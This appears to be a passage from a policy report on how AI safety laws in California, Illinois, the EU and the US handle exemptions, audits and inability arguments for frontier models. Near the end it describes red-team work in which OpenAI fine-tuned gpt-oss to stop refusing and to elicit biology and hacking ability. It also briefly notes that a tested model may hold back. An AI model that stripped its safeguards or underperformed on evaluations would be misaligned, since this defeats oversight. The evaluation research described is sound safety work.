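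The developer has to leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for what it doesn't know about the reference model.

Suppose Larch has fully assessed its main model and now trains a smaller one. If the smaller model scores lower on every relevant biology benchmark but higher on a hacking benchmark, Larch can probably use the easier rules for biological risk but not for cyberattacks, because the comparison applies to one systemic risk at a time. Comparing models risk by risk is more careful than comparing their general capability, as SB 1047 did.

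The easing is also smaller than SB 1047's exemption. For the risks where the small model qualifies, Larch doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release or give them free access afterward. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, Larch may also be excused from publishing summaries of its safety documents. Before putting the model on the market, Larch still has to do its own assessment and send the AI Office a report that explains why it thinks the model qualifies. The code doesn't require Larch to wait for the Office to agree.

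Fern would find it hard to use Larch's model as its reference. Under the code, a developer is presumed to know enough about its own models. The same applies to another developer's model if it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights, but it will rarely have this for a rival's closed model. The code therefore mostly helps companies that release several models, whereas SB 1047's comparison also helped companies that were following a competitor.

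If the reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a dangerous capability in it, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete everything it skipped, which is a long time if the newer model has the same capability.

Samwald and colleagues include a separate exemption from the code's security commitment. A developer doesn't have to protect a model against theft if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing a model that is worse at everything, but a model that is inferior overall could still be better at designing toxins, and the code doesn't specify how to compare the two models.

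#### Systems that are not high-risk

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, the products that companies build with models. It treats systems as high-risk if they have certain listed uses, such as hiring. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, however, a system with a listed use isn't high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system with a listed use is always high-risk if it profiles people.

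The company judges this for itself and doesn't need anyone's permission. It has to record its assessment before putting the system on the market, show the record to national authorities on request, and register the system. A program that only converts job applications into a standard file format could qualify as doing a narrow procedural task. This is close to SB 1047's method, but the question is much easier because a company can usually tell whether its product converts files or ranks candidates, while Larch might need months of expert testing to find out what its model can do.

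In the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that simplified the AI Act, the Commission proposed deleting the registration duty for systems that their developers judged not to be high-risk. The Council and Parliament both put it back, according to the law firm A&O Shearman. The final text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the self-assessment rules and the article on registration unchanged. The additions to Article 6 concern the safety components of products. Registration is a small burden, and without it an authority would have trouble finding out which companies had judged their own systems not high-risk, let alone checking whether they were right.

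#### Open-source models

Developers that release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source license can avoid some of the Act's documentation duties. To qualify, they must meet conditions on the license and on making money from the model, and publish the model's weights and information about its design and use. They don't have to prove the model is harmless.

The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights of a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP has the same extra duties as a company with a closed model, unless the Commission accepts that its model is an exception. This limit is sensible because, although openness makes much of the paperwork unnecessary by letting users examine the model, it also makes a dangerous capability harder to contain.

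### Permits and waivers in American proposals

In April 2024, two months after Wiener introduced SB 1047, the advocacy group Center for AI Policy published a much stricter federal proposal. The group's *Model Legislation* (2024) would require permits for advanced AI and create a government office to run the system, with emergency powers. It also includes a fast-track exemption form.

The technology writer Neil Chilson criticized the proposal in *Reason* magazine for regulating harmless AI systems, such as weather models. The Center for AI Policy replied in its *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine* that the bill explicitly exempts such systems so that it can focus on the most advanced and potentially dangerous ones. Both sides have a point if an exemption depends on a form, because Nettle could be free of the permit rules and still have to explain its weather model to a federal office.

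A form of this kind works well for models that are obviously harmless. An official can read a one-page description of Nettle's model and approve it within the hour, but would learn very little from a one-page description of Fern's, because a general-purpose model's description doesn't show what it can do. A fast track can take easy cases out of the queue, but the hard ones still need a real investigation.

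The other federal proposal, from the opposite political direction, is the SANDBOX Act, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced on September 10, 2025. AGORA's copy, *S 2750 SANDBOX Act 2025* (2025), collected in February 2026, lists it as proposed but not enacted. The bill would let companies apply to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) for a temporary waiver or modification of federal rules. It covers testing AI products and methods, experimenting with them, or temporarily offering them to consumers.

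This is a waiver in the sense described earlier, so the applicant doesn't have to show that its model lacks dangerous capabilities. According to Tech Policy Press's *US Senator Ted Cruz Proposes Program to Waive Federal Regulations*, the applicant does have to report incidents and describe foreseeable risks, including risks to health and safety, economic damage and unfair or deceptive trade practices. It also remains liable if its product harms someone.

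The bill gives the agency that administers the rule 90 days to approve or deny the application, and allows one 30-day extension. If the agency misses the deadline, the head of OSTP must presume it doesn't object, as Legisletter's *S. 2750* explains. If the agency asks for changes, the applicant has 60 days to revise the application, and the agency then has up to 60 more to review it. The waiver takes effect when the head of OSTP provides a written agreement, which is due within 45 days of approval. It lasts two years, and OSTP can renew it four times, for a total of ten years. Steptoe's *A Proposed Framework for Enforcement Discretion Could Significantly Advance Deployment of AI* notes that the program would end after 12 years unless Congress renewed it.

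The advocacy group Public Citizen objects that waivers would be automatic if an agency failed to act in time, and that the head of OSTP could overrule an agency that said no. "Automatic" is a little too strong, since a waiver would still need the written agreement. But an agency with the relevant expertise would lose its say if it was too busy to meet the deadline, and the final decision would belong to a White House official whose job includes promoting technology. The second objection seems more serious, because a bigger budget could help agencies meet the deadline but wouldn't stop OSTP from overruling them.

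The main routes differ a great deal in what happens when the authority does nothing.

| Route | Who makes the judgment | What the company has to show | Deadline for the authority | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exception under Article 52 | The Commission | The model is not among the most advanced, or presents no systemic risk for another reason | None in the article | The full duties continue |
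| "Similarly safe or safer" under the EU code | The developer, which sends its reasons to the AI Office | Scores no higher than a safe reference model's, and no other sign of greater risk | None | The developer uses the easier rules |
| Not high-risk under Article 6 | The developer, which records its reasons and registers the system | The system meets one of four conditions, poses no significant risk and profiles nobody | None | The ordinary rules for other AI systems apply |
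| Waiver under the SANDBOX Act | The head of OSTP, after consulting the agency | The application describes the foreseeable risks | 90 days, or 120 with an extension | OSTP presumes that the agency does not object |

For a model that might cause a catastrophe, the Article 52 rule is the safest of these. Under the SANDBOX rule, an overworked agency would let more applications through, and the difficult ones would be the most likely to pass without a decision because they take longest to review. A deadline still helps the company, so legislators could give the regulator 120 days to decide and let the company appeal if the regulator misses the deadline, with the duties continuing in the meantime.

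### The case for deciding first

A company that has spent $150 million on a model has strong reasons to read mixed test results favorably, while a regulator has no financial stake in it. A regulator can also compare claims from all the developers and notice when one company's test leaves out something that two others found. SB 1047 left developers to keep up with each other's findings, but a regulator that reads every claim already has those findings in one place.

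Deciding before release matters most for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. If the Commission refuses the exception, Larch still has to assess and control the model's risks before it releases anything.

Developers also gain some certainty. A company with an acceptance decision from the Commission knows that it doesn't have to meet the extra duties unless the facts change or the information it gave was wrong. A developer that exempted itself under SB 1047 would have had no such assurance.

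However, regulators have their own incentive to refuse exemptions, even for harmless models. An official who exempts a model that later helps someone attack a power grid will be publicly tied to the decision, whereas refusing to exempt a harmless model hurts one company and few people hear about it. Refusal is the easy answer when the developer also bears the burden of proof. The EU's requirement to give reasons and let the developer respond makes lazy refusals harder, but it also makes each claim take longer.

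The regulator also gets most of its information from the developer. If Larch's biologists missed a dangerous capability, an official who reads their report will probably miss it too. An official can more easily catch a missing test or a bad argument, such as a claim that relies on safeguards. To catch an honest mistake about what the model can do, the regulator needs to test the model or have someone else test it. So the benefit of a prior decision depends on how much work the regulator puts into checking each claim.

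### How much work the claims would be

LexisNexis's summary *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) already described the Commission as under-resourced in February 2025, before any of the duties for general-purpose models applied. Whether this shortage would make an application system unworkable depends mainly on how many models pass the threshold each year, what share of their developers claim an exception, and how many hours each claim takes.

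The following figures are assumptions to show the scale of the problem. Suppose 60 new models a year pass 10^25 FLOP and 15 of them pass 10^26. An official works 1,600 hours a year. Reviewing a claim on paper takes 400 hours: 40 to check the compute estimate, 120 to compare benchmark results, 80 to question the developer, and 160 to draft a decision, hear the developer's reply and finalize the decision. If the regulator's own experts also test the model for dangerous capabilities, the review takes 2,000 hours.

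| Threshold and claims per year | Full-time staff, paper review | Full-time staff, with testing |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP, a third of developers claim (20) | 5 | 25 |
| 10^25 FLOP, all developers claim (60) | 15 | 75 |
| 10^26 FLOP, a third of developers claim (5) | 1.25 | 6.25 |
| 10^26 FLOP, all developers claim (15) | 3.75 | 18.75 |

If 30 people in the AI Office had the right technical skills, paper review of 20 claims would occupy a sixth of them. Testing the same 20 models would occupy nearly all of them, and testing 60 would take more than twice the 30 available. The workload objection is therefore weak against paper review but strong against thorough testing of every model. Doubling the number of models would double every figure in the table.

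Officials may be able to apply the EU's test by reviewing documents alone, since they can judge whether Fern's model is behind the leading models largely from compute and benchmark scores. To judge whether it has a hazardous capability, as SB 1047 required, they would often need experts in biology or computer security. The EU's test is a worse measure of danger, but it costs much less to apply.

Averages also hide queues. Five officials have about 667 hours a month between them. If ten claims arrived at once and each needed 400 hours, the team would take six months to clear them. Under the EU's rule, developers would have to meet the full duties while they waited. If those duties cost $2 million a year, the last developer in the queue would spend about $1 million before getting a decision. Under a permit system, that developer might be unable to start training for six months, which would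 do it far more harm. With a 120-day deadline like the SANDBOX Act's, the team would finish six claims, and the other four would still be undecided at the deadline.

A regulator would probably find it harder to hire qualified reviewers than to fund their work, because the companies they would be regulating want to hire them too. At $150 an hour, a 400-hour review costs $60,000. Training a model with 10^25 FLOP would have cost about $7 million at the lower of Jack Clark's 2024 estimates, so a fee that covered the review would add less than 1% to that cost. A 2,000-hour investigation would cost $300,000 and add about 4%.

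The AI Office also has to handle these claims alongside its other work. The Omnibus gave the Office sole responsibility for many AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. When a national authority asks it to look into a suspected violation by one of those systems, the Office has four months to say whether it will act. Claims for exceptions have no such deadline, so an overstretched office would probably leave them until last. The Omnibus says the Office should receive "adequate resources", but subject to the EU's normal budget process.

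Unlike regulators in the American states, the Commission can reduce its work by raising the compute threshold. The Act requires it to adjust the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and it can do so by a delegated act, which doesn't need the full legislative process. Under the assumptions above, raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would remove 45 models a year from the queue, most of them well behind the leading models. If one of the 45 turned out to be dangerous, the Commission could still designate it. A regulator that keeps its threshold up to date would mostly decide claims about models whose danger is in doubt.

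SB 1047's Frontier Model Division would have had much less work, because it would have reviewed certifications only once a year and ruled on none of them. If five developers with models over 10^26 FLOP claimed the exemption and each filing took 40 hours to read, the division would have spent 200 hours a year on them, or an eighth of one official's time. Guidance and benchmarks would have taken far longer. But a certification that arrived just after the yearly review would have waited almost 12 months for the next one, and the developer could have published the weights on the first day of that wait. Reviewing the same five claims on paper before any exemption took effect would take 2,000 hours and require a little more than one additional official.

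## Outside assessors decide: audits and accredited verifiers

A regulator may struggle to hire the biologists and security experts it needs, and a developer has reasons to judge its own model leniently. Some people would therefore have private assessors evaluate models under state supervision. If legislators used assessors to grant exemptions, Larch would have an accredited body test its finished model. If that body certified that the model lacked hazardous capabilities, Larch would be exempt from most of its duties.

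California and Illinois both passed laws on outside assessors in 2026, but the laws use them to check developers and do not exempt anyone from any duty.

### SB 1047 from optional to required

The June 5, 2024 text of California's SB 1047 required developers without an exemption to audit whether they were following their own safety protocols, "including through third parties as appropriate". Exempt developers did not have to do any audits. The bill also provided for accrediting outsiders to certify developers, but developers did not have to use them.

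The committee that removed the exemption also made outside certification compulsory from 2028. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), the Frontier Model Division would have accredited the auditors. Because a model needed the certificate before release, an auditor who refused to sign or was slow could have held up its release. The annual audit that replaced the certificate in August gave auditors no such power, because a developer could release a model months before receiving a bad report.

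### California regulates the auditors first

After the veto, California's legislators repeatedly proposed audit requirements and then removed them. One version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, and bills on chatbots and medical AI had similar clauses. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis from July, found that none of these requirements had become law. The staff thought a letter from the California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups might explain why. The groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked settled procedures, a framework for auditors' conduct and enough resources for complex audits. The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit and how.

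Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026 that start to supply those rules. SB 813 creates approved assessors called independent verification organizations (IVOs). The signed text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to publish criteria for choosing them. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI model, has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, so two IVOs could test the same model quite differently. Each IVO later reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any funding changes that bear on its independence.

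Nobody has to use an IVO. The statute states that a developer doesn't need an audit to build or release a model in California, and the office of the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, calls the system a "voluntary flexible framework" (Senator McNerney's office).

A developer that volunteers gets much less than the bill first offered. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes the March 2025 version as giving civil immunity for harm caused by a model that a private body had certified. An early summary of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a weaker protection, a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Both are closer to a safe harbor than to an exemption. If someone had used Larch's certified model to damage a water system, the victims would have had no claim against Larch under the immunity version, but under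 the presumption they could have won by proving that Larch was careless despite its certificate.

The signed law has neither. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Larch could show the jury a good report, but the victims could presumably use a bad one against Larch. So a cautious lawyer might advise Larch to commission an audit only if it expected to pass.

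The second bill, AB 1405, covers auditors who check whether a company's internal controls satisfy state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell or carry out such an audit in California without registering with the same agency, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registration is weaker than accreditation because the law doesn't direct the agency to test an auditor's competence. An auditor submits its contact details, qualifications, standard procedures and a description of its services.

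The law does set rules of conduct:

- An auditor can't examine its own work or have an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such an interest.
- Someone who had material responsibility for the matter under audit as the company's employee can't audit it for the next 12 months.
- Auditors can't seek or accept a job with the company while they work on the audit. An earlier version extended this ban to the 12 months afterward, which would have done more to stop auditors from pleasing a future employer.

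Under AB 1405, the auditor gives its report to the company, and no one is required to publish it or send it to the state. The report must describe any material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. Licensed accountants count as meeting most of these rules if they follow their profession's standards, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints against them.

### Illinois requires the audit first

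From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third-party auditor each year, although the state has no system for approving auditors. The statute, as passed by the Illinois General Assembly, requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The developer decides who meets that description. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, but the developer may pay the auditor as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

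The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency, and assesses the developer's internal controls. It doesn't have to judge for itself whether a model is dangerous. If Fern's framework relied on a poor biology test and Fern ran that test exactly as promised, the auditor could report that Fern had substantially complied. Fern, with its rich parent, would have to pay for this audit, and Larch would not.

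Fern would then have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and to send the redacted copy to the state. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the act's civil penalties also apply to a large developer that fails to have the audit done. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. The act sets no penalty specifically for an unfavorable audit report, but the developer could be liable for the violations the report reveals.

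| Law | Who approves the assessor | Who pays | What the assessor examines | What a developer gains by passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, committee version | The Frontier Model Division | Presumably the developer | Whether the developer has met its duties | It may use and release the model |
| SB 813 (California) | The Government Operations Agency | The developer may pay, at market rates | The risks of a model or system | Evidence it can use in a lawsuit |
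| AB 1405 (California) | The same agency registers auditors but need not test their competence | Usually the company | Internal controls needed to comply with state law | Nothing under AB 1405 itself |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Nobody; the developer picks someone who meets the statute's conditions | The developer | Compliance with the rules on frameworks and transparency | It has met one of its own duties |

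None of these laws releases a developer from its duties or gives it a complete defense in court. SB 315 subjects developers to a check and adds to their costs, SB 813 gives them some help with a jury, and AB 1405 regulates the assessors.

### The case for outside assessors

*Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, sets out the most developed version of the idea and predates all of these bills. Under the proposal, a government decides what outcomes it wants, such as an acceptable level of risk, and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Companies have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators but can choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better ways to reach the government's targets, and the government monitors their results and revokes the licenses of those that fail.

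Such firms could match what AI companies pay specialists, which few public agencies can do. They could also use the same staff for several governments. On the assumptions in the previous section, testing 15 models a year at 2,000 hours each would require almost 19 people. Three states that each built their own team would need about 56 people to run the same tests three times. Accepting one assessor's report would keep the total at 19. SB 813 encourages this kind of sharing by directing the agency to accept, where practicable, reports that a company prepared for substantially similar requirements elsewhere.

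Supporters of SB 813 made a similar argument about the division of labor. The Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organization, praised the bill in July because the state would set the public-interest outcomes and independent experts would verify whether AI systems achieved them. At that time, the bill still provided for a state commission to write safety standards for AI systems. The signed law instead has the agency write criteria for assessors, so California approves the private experts but has not set the targets they are supposed to enforce.

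Some developers want more than either state requires. In a June 2026 essay quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that a qualified third party should test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the authorities to be able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed. Anthropic's accompanying proposal would give evaluators the developer's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models. The evaluator would state in a published review whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims, and the developer generally could not restrict what the evaluator published, except for confidential information.

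This comes much closer to an assessment that could support an exemption, because the evaluator would judge the risk itself. Nettle, the company with the weather model, could get a short report saying there was nothing to find. An assessor that had already tested Larch's model could compare Fern's model with it without showing Fern Larch's secrets, which would solve Fern's problem under the EU's code. However, Anthropic didn't propose using the reports this way. Its support also doesn't show that the costs are low for everyone, since a company of its size can afford an evaluator more easily than a newcomer can.

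The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan federal draft from the same month, would have a national center license IVOs. Large frontier developers would have to hire one twice a year, and the center could pass its findings to the attorney general. The IVO would verify compliance and assess whether the developer's safety framework was adequate. The Illinois auditor doesn't have to make that adequacy assessment.

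### Who chooses and pays

One objection is that the developer is the assessor's customer. California and Illinois both forbid payments that depend on the result, but that only prevents the crudest kind of pressure. Larch could pay its assessor $300,000 regardless of the report's findings, then hire a different one the following year. An assessor that hoped to keep the contract for five years would depend on Larch's goodwill for $1.5 million in fees.

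Competition can make this worse. Suppose one assessor spends 2,000 hours fine-tuning Larch's model to bring out dangerous abilities, and another spends 400 hours and charges a fifth as much. Both write honest reports, but the second is less likely to find anything. A developer that wants a clean result will prefer the second for both its price and its likely result, and the first will lose business until it shortens its tests. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government would notice and withdraw licenses. But when catastrophes are rare, a lenient assessor could operate for years before a bad outcome exposed it.

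*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, shows how badly such a system can work. It reports a two-year field experiment on 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat that needed environmental audits. Factories there chose and paid their own auditors, and about half the plants in the study continued to do so. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians remeasured pollution at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

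Under the usual arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The better audits also led the plants to cut their pollution.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the main comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment and how much from the repeat measurements. AI assessors might also behave better than Gujarat's auditors did, because they would have fewer clients and more public attention. But those auditors were misreporting something anyone with the right instrument could check. Dangerous capabilities are much harder to measure, so assessors have more room to make lenient judgments that nobody can prove wrong.

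### Too few assessors and too little access

Soon after Illinois passed its law, two columnists complained that it "describes a profession that does not exist" (Malackowski and Malackowski 2026, *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*). The dates support them, since Illinois developers must start hiring auditors in January 2028, the same month that California's criteria for IVOs are due and a year before California's registry opens. Unless California works ahead of its deadline, the first Illinois audits will take place before either state has approved an assessor.

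Accounting firms will probably fill some of the gap. They know how to check internal controls, which is most of what Illinois requires, and they can hire safety experts for the rest. This arrangement would work poorly for exemptions, which depend entirely on what the model can do.

An assessor deciding on an exemption would also need more access than Illinois guarantees. The statute gives auditors all materials "reasonably necessary" for checking compliance, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But the developer may require them to work on its premises and may restrict note taking and copying. These precautions are reasonable for trade secrets, and they still let an auditor read a protocol. To test for a hazardous capability in the way SB 1047 described, however, the assessor would have to fine-tune a copy of the model with its safeguards removed, and the Illinois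 act doesn't mention such access.

AB 1405's rule that auditors disclose gaps in their access would help here. If Larch refused to allow fine-tuning, the auditor would have to disclose that in the report, and a law could bar any exemption based on a report with such a gap.

### Making assessors more independent

The Gujarat experiment suggests the most direct remedy, which is to stop developers from choosing and paying their own assessors. A state agency could keep a list of approved bodies and assign one at random to each developer. The list would need to be fairly long. If two of the six approved assessors had advised Larch and two more had no biologists, the agency would have only two to draw from.

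Anthropic's proposal includes government or pooled funding for evaluators, so that they don't depend on any one developer. Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its act and could collect audit fees the same way. The agency would still have to set a fee high enough to cover thorough testing, because an assessor with a fixed fee and no competitors has a reason to do as little as possible.

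Repeat testing would address that, because an assessor wouldn't know in advance which of its results the state would check. If the state used its own experts to retest a third of 15 models, at 2,000 hours each, it would need about six full-time staff instead of the 19 required to test them all. The state would therefore still have to hire some experts.

Supervision can also be expensive. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reports an agency estimate that running an earlier version of the auditor program would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. At $150 an hour, testing all 15 models directly would cost $4.5 million. The comparison is rough, since the program covers auditors of every kind of AI system, including hiring software. Still, it suggests that private assessors would help more with a shortage of experts than with a shortage of money.

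Legislators could also penalize assessors for careless work. Under AB 1405, an auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer it to the attorney general. SB 813 lets the agency plan for suspending an IVO whose conduct casts doubt on its competence or objectivity. Neither gives victims an express right to sue an assessor that wrongly cleared a model. Such a right would encourage care, but an assessor that earned $300,000 from a test could not pay for $500 million of damage. It would need insurance, and an insurer might refuse to cover it or insist that it certify only the most obviously harmless models. Capping damages at, for example, ten times the fee would leave the assessor with $3 million at risk, twice what it could earn from five years of Larch's business.

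## Whether a dangerous capability can be ruled out

An exemption for an individual model rests on a claim that the model can't do something dangerous. Developers, regulators and outside assessors would all have to judge that claim, so changing who decides doesn't help if nobody has good evidence for the claim.

Researchers use the term "inability argument" for the usual way of supporting a claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. It is one kind of safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers also write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes inability arguments as claims that an AI system would be too weak to be dangerous even if its developer published the weights and removed every restriction. SB 1047's exemption required nearly the same thing, since a developer couldn't rely on the model to refuse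 harmful requests.

### The argument step by step

Suppose Larch, the hypothetical frontier company, wants to show that its finished model can't help anyone attack a water system. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through such an argument for cyberattacks. *Safety Cases* adds a premise about changes to the model after testing. Larch can combine the two into a five-step argument.

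| Step | What Larch does | How the step can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Name the harm | Lists who might attack, how, and what they might attack | Larch overlooks a method, perhaps because governments keep it secret |
| Find where the model would have to help | Picks safe tasks that stand in for each stage of an attack, such as finding a planted flaw in practice software | The tasks are poor stand-ins, or several modest abilities add up to a serious one |
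| Test with strong elicitation | Gives the model good tools, prompts and fine-tuning, and compares its scores with those of people at known skill levels | The testers bring out too little of the model's ability, or the model holds back |
| Add a margin for later modification | Treats a score well below the dangerous level as already too high | Someone modifies the model in a way that adds more than the margin |
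| Conclude | Claims that the model creates no unacceptable risk of a cyberattack | Small doubts at each step add up to a large one |

Larch can save work at the first step by starting with the attacks that need the least skill. Goemans and colleagues reason that if the model can't help an untrained person with the simplest serious attack, it is unlikely to be dangerous in other ways. That is plausible, but language models don't always acquire skills in the order people do, so Larch would be wise to also test a few harder attacks.

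To decide which scores are dangerous, Larch needs to know how people perform without the model. If a cybersecurity apprentice solves 40% of the tasks and an untrained person solves 5%, a model that raises the untrained person's score to 40% has effectively brought them to an apprentice's level. Goemans and colleagues would ideally measure this in experiments, though volunteers may not try as hard as a real attacker.

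Larch can't write tests for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of. For these, Goemans and colleagues rely on the developer to watch for new attacks after release, revise its argument, and take the model offline in an emergency, though nobody can recall an open-weight model. SB 1047 would have freed an exempt developer from the duty to be able to shut its model down, so the exemption would have removed some of the precautions that the argument for granting it depended on.

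The doubts also add up. If Larch is 95% sure of each of the first four steps, and mistakes at different steps are unrelated, it can be only about 81% sure that all four hold. A failed step leaves the conclusion unsupported, though it doesn't make the model dangerous. The bill didn't specify whether 81% would count as "reasonable assurance". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also sketches an inability argument, and cautions that a case built this way might not be sound even for near-future systems.

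None of this should be much of a problem for Nettle. Its weather model can't read instructions or write code, so the argument ends at the second step because the model couldn't help with any stage of an attack.

### Predicting a capability before training

Before training, Larch has no model to test, so it must replace the third step with a forecast. Scaling laws give good forecasts of a model's average error in predicting text. To forecast a particular skill, Larch also needs to know how that skill depends on the error.

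*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often a simple formula described how task performance changed as models improved. The formula worked for 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse as models improved, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then shot up. The last pattern is the most worrying for an exemption, because a developer that extrapolated from small models would see no sign of the skill.

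The patterns also changed with the setup. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another, even though the two studies shared some of their training data. Differences as small as the number of answer choices may have affected the results.

The tasks were ordinary, such as reading comprehension, so these results don't show that dangerous skills in particular are unpredictable. The models in one of the studies were also small by current standards, with at most a billion parameters, and Lourie and colleagues think better methods might make prediction more reliable. But a developer that wants an exemption has to show that its forecast works for the skill in question, and these results give it no reason to assume that it does.

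*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) likewise describes a mixed record of predicting skills, but notes that models with the same prediction error tend to have the same capabilities, even when nobody could have said in advance what those capabilities would be. Fern, the company a year behind, may not know whether its model will be able to find software flaws. But if it expects the model's prediction error to be no lower than that of a model experts have already tested for this ability, it can use their findings.

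This supports the comparison that SB 1047 allowed before training, with two qualifications. Lourie and colleagues found that the relationship between error and skill depends on the training data, so the comparison is weaker if Fern uses a very different mix of data. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites research showing that the later stages of training can produce large differences between models that used similar amounts of compute, and Fern will rarely know how a rival carried out those stages. Comparing models benchmark by benchmark, as the EU code does, partly addresses this, but before training Fern can only forecast its model's scores.

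Some researchers instead forecast what the best models will be able to do by a certain date. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six forecasting methods by fitting each to older models and checking it against newer ones, using 38 models in all. The best method used a model's release date to estimate its general ability, then used that estimate to predict its score on a particular benchmark. Its typical error was about 8 percentage points for the leading models. Predicting the score directly from training compute gave an error of about 12 points.

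In February 2025, they used a similar method to forecast January 2026 scores on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They expected 55% from models with a simple setup and 66% from models with a carefully designed one, but warned that both figures might be too low because they ignored gains from longer reasoning. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) projects an index of general capability three years ahead, but calls the forecast naive because progress could slow down or speed up.

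Such forecasts can help a legislature decide when to review a threshold. They are less useful to Larch, which needs to know about the one model it is about to train. An 8-point error matters little for a model 40 points below the dangerous level, but a great deal for one 5 points below it.

A developer can therefore make a reasonable case before training that its model will be weaker overall than one that experts have tested, but it can't make a good case that a model more capable than any other will lack one particular skill. The June text of SB 1047 was roughly right to let Fern claim an exemption in advance and to make Larch wait.

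### Testing a finished model

Once training ends, testers can measure the model directly, but the result depends on how hard they try. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, some simple tools and a set of real software problems, and it solved about 33% of them. The best public setup using the same model solved 62.2%. Someone who tested only the simple setup would have measured about half the success rate the model could reach, even if they weren't trying to get a low score.

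Goemans and colleagues want testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until further effort brings little gain, and then let independent reviewers read the records. They accept less effort when the concern is an amateur attacker. If the concern is a government, even the best effort may not be enough, because a government could have private collections of software flaws to train the model on.

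OpenAI carried out an unusually thorough test of this kind before it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make the larger model as capable as possible in biology and hacking (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for compute, but who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

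The researchers first used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to train the model to stop refusing. This brought its refusals of unsafe requests close to zero and left its general ability intact. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser, and another on 264 hacking challenges.

The biology results show that testing only the model as released can miss a dangerous capability. On one set of long-form questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

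Wallace and colleagues also compared the modified model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High", the level at which its safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. The modified model scored one point higher than o3 on one of the four biology tests and lower on the other three. The two models scored about the same on additional tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks.

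The extra training barely improved the models' hacking. Any gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and no model could complete an attack on any of five simulated networks without hints. Other ways of improving performance added at most four percentage points. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker who can practice in private might accept that many attempts, but one working on a live system would probably be noticed long before reaching 367.

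OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed these tests and concluded that the model hadn't reached High in either area. OpenAI then released the weights.

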